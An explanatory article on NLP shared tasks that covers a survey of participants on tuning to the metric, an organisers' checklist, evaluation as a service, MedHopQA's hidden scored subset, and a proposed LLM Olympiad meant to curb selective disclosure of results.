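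Respondents answered most of the main questions on a four-point scale with no neutral option. The table combines the two agreeing answers unless otherwise noted.

| Statement | Response |
|---|---|
| Well-resourced groups have an unfair advantage | 81% agreed |
| I tend to report positive rather than negative results | 70% agreed |
| I tend to tune my system to the measure rather than to real use | 66% agreed |
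| Some shared tasks have results that are hard to replicate | 64% said yes |
| Organisers should be able to enter their own tasks | 60% leaned towards "always" |
| Organisers should release the data afterwards | 83% strongly agreed |
| Organisers should name the measures when they announce the task | 85% strongly agreed |
| I am satisfied with how researchers organise shared tasks | 62% agreed |

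The answers about tuning are the most revealing because respondents were describing their own behaviour. Two-thirds tended to tune their systems for the score rather than for real-life use, as critics of shared tasks had long suspected, and 40% said they always did. Several explained that they entered to win, so they had to tune for the score. Others pointed out that some tasks have no obvious real-life use to tune for.

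Respondents were less sure that success in a shared task was important for future funding. Only 29% held a strong opinion, and they were evenly divided. Comments suggested that a good result helped but was not crucial.

Many of the complaints were about things organisers could fix. Some organisers had changed the scoring measure during a competition or released data late. Two people said the four-page limit on system descriptions in some tasks was too short. Others complained that leading teams had refused to publish their code or explain what had worked. The good experiences people often mentioned were joining a research community and learning a new subject quickly.

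The percentages are only a rough guide to opinion in the field. The researchers recruited people through mailing lists and social media, so those with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Several statements asked people to agree that a problem existed, which can increase agreement. The researchers labelled only the ends of each scale and often offered no "not sure" option. Early in the survey, most people said their shared tasks had been clear and transparent, but their later answers were more critical.

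Parra Escartín and colleagues turned the responses into a checklist of 36 questions for organisers. Half deal with transparency, such as whether organisers and annotators may compete, whether the annotation guidelines are public, and whether crowd workers received fair pay. Another 12 cover reporting and replication, including whether teams must release their code and whether they can add an error analysis. The remaining six concern how organisers will rank the systems and whether they have announced the measures.

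The checklist takes organisers little effort and could prevent many of the misunderstandings in the survey. But nobody enforces it, and organisers who follow it mostly just have to state their rules, which they can still choose themselves. An organiser who competes can comply by saying so, and a task can still favour teams with the most computers.

Some organisers had already tried to reduce the embarrassment of a low rank. The E2E NLG Challenge, a language generation competition, let teams in the bottom half withdraw or remain anonymous. Others can still see a weak result if the team stays anonymous, but not if it withdraws.

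### Submitting software instead of answers

In evaluation as a service, organisers keep the test data on their own computers and teams send in programs or connect to the data through a controlled interface. Teams can therefore work with data that are too private, too large or too restricted by copyright to hand out. Netflix showed the danger of handing out private data when it released ratings that others could trace to its members. The method also preserves working software, which often disappears when researchers change jobs.

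The 2015 shared task at CoNLL, a conference on language learning by computers, used a platform called TIRA. Its subject was shallow discourse parsing, or identifying how statements in a text are related, for example as cause and effect. Each team's entry went through these steps:

1. The team received a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but runs on TIRA's servers, and installed its program there.
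2. The team developed the program with training data that it could see.
3. TIRA copied the whole virtual machine into a secure area with no internet connection and ran the program on the hidden test data.
4. TIRA saved the output and deleted the copy, so that no test data could leak out with it.
5. The organisers' scoring program compared the output with the answer key.

Sixteen teams submitted software, and Hanbury and colleagues say that the new procedure did not reduce participation. One respondent to the 2017 survey said that the shallow discourse parsing task had a particularly good evaluation procedure.

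The greatest benefit of collecting programs is that organisers can later run them on a new data set to find out whether the original ranking still holds, without asking the teams to take part again. Ordinary submissions contain only answers to the old test, so they can't be reused like this. PAN, a series on questions such as who wrote a text, had collected more than 150 programs.

But a program can be available for testing without being open. The organisers of TREC's Total Recall track, which tested methods for finding nearly every relevant document, designed their system partly to assure teams that nobody could easily copy their proprietary software. Other researchers might be able to repeat such a result without learning how the program achieved it. To make the method open too, organisers would have to require the code or a full description.

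Evaluation as a service moves much of the work and cost to the organisers, who must provide computers, keep them secure and help teams whose programs fail. Running the programs can be a lot of work even without a platform like TIRA. In MIREX, the music series, copyright prevents the organisers from distributing the recordings, so the principal organiser ran the submitted programs by hand. Teams also cannot see where their systems went wrong on the test texts unless the organisers release those texts later.

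Running every program on the same computers makes conditions more equal during the test, but a rich team can still train a larger model beforehand. Cutting off internet access also excludes systems that send each question to a company's language model. Organisers can allow such connections, but the company then receives the test questions.

The approach remains in use in medicine. *Overview of the ClinIQLink 2025 Shared Task on Medical Question-Answering* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes a competition on questions at the level of a general practitioner. Teams packaged their systems in containers, which bundle a program with the other software it needs, and the organisers ran them on an online platform or a university computer cluster.

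### A thousand questions hidden among ten thousand

MedHopQA, part of BioCreative IX in 2025, protected its test while letting teams run their own systems. Its questions were about diseases, genes and chemicals, mostly concerning rare diseases, and each answer required information from two linked Wikipedia articles. Teams had to answer in at most three words and could add a longer explanation.

The organisers published about 10,000 questions without answers and scored only 1,000 of them, without saying which. *UETQuintet at BioCreative IX -- MedHopQA* (2026), a participating team's paper, reports that teams had just 45 questions for development. The unscored questions seem to have passed for scored ones. *Ensemble multi-retrieval methodologies with reasoning model decision in multi-step biomedical QA* (Jung, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes all 10,000 as curated by experts, but the organisers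 say only 1,000 were.

Developers gain much less from looking up answers by hand when they do not know which questions will be scored. Suppose a system answers 87% of 10,000 questions correctly, only 1,000 of the questions are scored, and its developers have time to check 500 answers. If they knew which 1,000 counted, they could correct about 65 errors (500 × 0.13) and raise their score by 6.5 percentage points. If they had to choose from all 10,000, only about 50 of the questions they checked would count, and correcting the six or seven errors among these would add less than 0.7 points.

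*MedHopQA* (2026), a later description of the data, also presents the design as protection against contamination. The published file contains the questions but not the answers, so a model trained on it can't memorise the answer key from it. However, companies commonly train models on Wikipedia, so a model may still be able to answer from facts in its training data without combining two articles.

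Repeated submissions could also weaken the protection, as on the Netflix leaderboard. If a team changes one answer and its score moves by a tenth of a point, the team learns that the question counts towards the score and which answer is right. Organisers must therefore limit how often teams can see their scores.

Thirteen teams made 48 submissions in the official round of MedHopQA. The table gives the best results from *Overview of the MedHopQA track at BioCreative IX* (2025). The baseline was a language model given no examples to learn from. Exact match requires the expected short answer, while the MedCPT score gives credit for the right biomedical concept in different words.

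| System | Exact match | MedCPT score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Best result | 87.3% | 89.3% |

On exact match, the best system made about two-thirds fewer errors than the baseline. The organisers credit techniques such as retrieval-augmented generation, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because teams could also use stronger models or combine several. Jung and colleagues entered a system that used models from OpenAI and Google. It produced three candidate answers to each question, two using Wikipedia and one using a web search, and another model then chose among them or wrote its own answer.

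Protecting the answers also made the results harder to check. The official scoring program accepts certain synonyms and variations in wording, but the organisers have not released the full list. Jung and colleagues therefore used their own stricter count in their analyses. They report 0.84 for their contest entry and 0.87 for a later version with newer models, but these figures may not be comparable with the official best of 87.3%.

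Some system descriptions were also missing from the proceedings. *Proceedings of the BioCreative IX Challenge and Workshop (BC9)* (2025) lists papers by nine of the 13 MedHopQA teams, so at least four did not explain their methods there, though some may have done so elsewhere. Hiding the questions protects the scores, but organisers need a separate rule to make teams publish their methods.

### The LLM Olympiad

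In March 2026, Cruz and Aji proposed a contest for large language models in which teams would not know what kind of task to expect. They took the idea from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants know the rules and prepare broadly but do not see the problems until the exam.

The proposals to change the format were partly a response to selective disclosure, in which developers test many versions of a system and publish only the best result, so readers do not know how many attempts it took. Some companies had done this on Chatbot Arena, testing up to 27 versions privately.

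The Olympiad would proceed as follows:

1. Organisers announce the rules, including the form of the answers, the time limits and the number of times a system may use outside tools.
2. Researchers propose tasks in confidence, and a small committee selects and edits them.
3. The committee locks the tasks in an encrypted file and publishes its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. If anyone alters the file later, the code will no longer match.
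4. Teams commit to a fixed version of their system before they learn anything about the tasks.
5. The organisers run every entry with the same software and settings.
6. After publishing the scores, they release the tasks and the scoring software so that others can check the results.

Committing to one version in advance removes the benefit of choosing a lucky result. Suppose a company has 27 equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and chance typically moves a measured score by one point. The best of the 27 will score about 72% on a known test. If the company enters that model in the Olympiad, its expected score is 70%, because luck on the old questions doesn't carry over to new ones. This works only if the organisers publish every result. If teams could withdraw after seeing their scores, as in the E2E NLG Challenge, they could again disclose only the results they liked.

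Keeping the type of task secret also prevents teams from tuning a system to a familiar format, since one task could require extraction and the next reasoning.

The proposal is less secure for models that companies keep on their own servers. A company could promise not to change its model during the test, but the organisers would have no technical way to detect every change or any outside help the model received. Cruz and Aji would therefore rank these models separately from those the organisers can run themselves. They also suggest repeating a few questions to check whether a model's behaviour changes. Inconsistent answers would be a warning sign but not proof, since a language model's answers can vary by chance.

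Good tasks would be hard to obtain. The people who write them would have to keep them secret and, under the simplest rule, could not enter a system in the same round. Organisers would also need new tasks for every round, because they publish the old ones. The first trial would have only five to ten tasks with 100 to 500 questions each, so the choice of tasks could easily decide the winner. A model that scored 4 points lower than another on four tasks but 20 points higher on a fifth would win by an average of 0.8 points. For this reason, Cruz and Aji want organisers to publish the result for each task. Their paper is a proposal and reports no trial.

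### What is lost without a known problem

A contest that nobody can prepare for measures how well a general system handles the unexpected. A database curator, however, usually wants to know how well software can do one particular job after skilled people have worked on it. Cruz and Aji accept that shared tasks are designed to measure this, and they want the Olympiad to complement them.

The Olympiad's rules would keep the type of task secret until teams had submitted their systems, which would exclude much of the work that has made shared tasks useful. BioCreative's organisers announced in advance that systems would have to find gene names, so teams could study why the names were difficult and build programs to find them. In CheckThat!, the fact-checking series, teams needed time to discuss what made a claim worth checking.

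Small teams might suffer most if no one could prepare for a task in advance. At BioASQ 2026, modest models trained on the task's own examples generally did better at extraction than models that generate text. Such training is one of the few ways a university group can compete with a company that has far more computing power. Without it, the advantage passes to whoever has the strongest general model, and few academic groups can afford to build one. Limits on computing time during the test would not change this, because most of the expense comes earlier, in training the model.

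Organisers could also keep only part of the problem secret, as the MUC-6 organisers did when they held back the subject of the event templates until four weeks before the test. A biomedical task could announce that systems will link gene names to database records but keep the species secret until shortly before the deadline. Unlike the Olympiad, this would still let teams tune their systems to the general type of task, but curators would learn how quickly a well-prepared system could adapt to a species it had not been built for.
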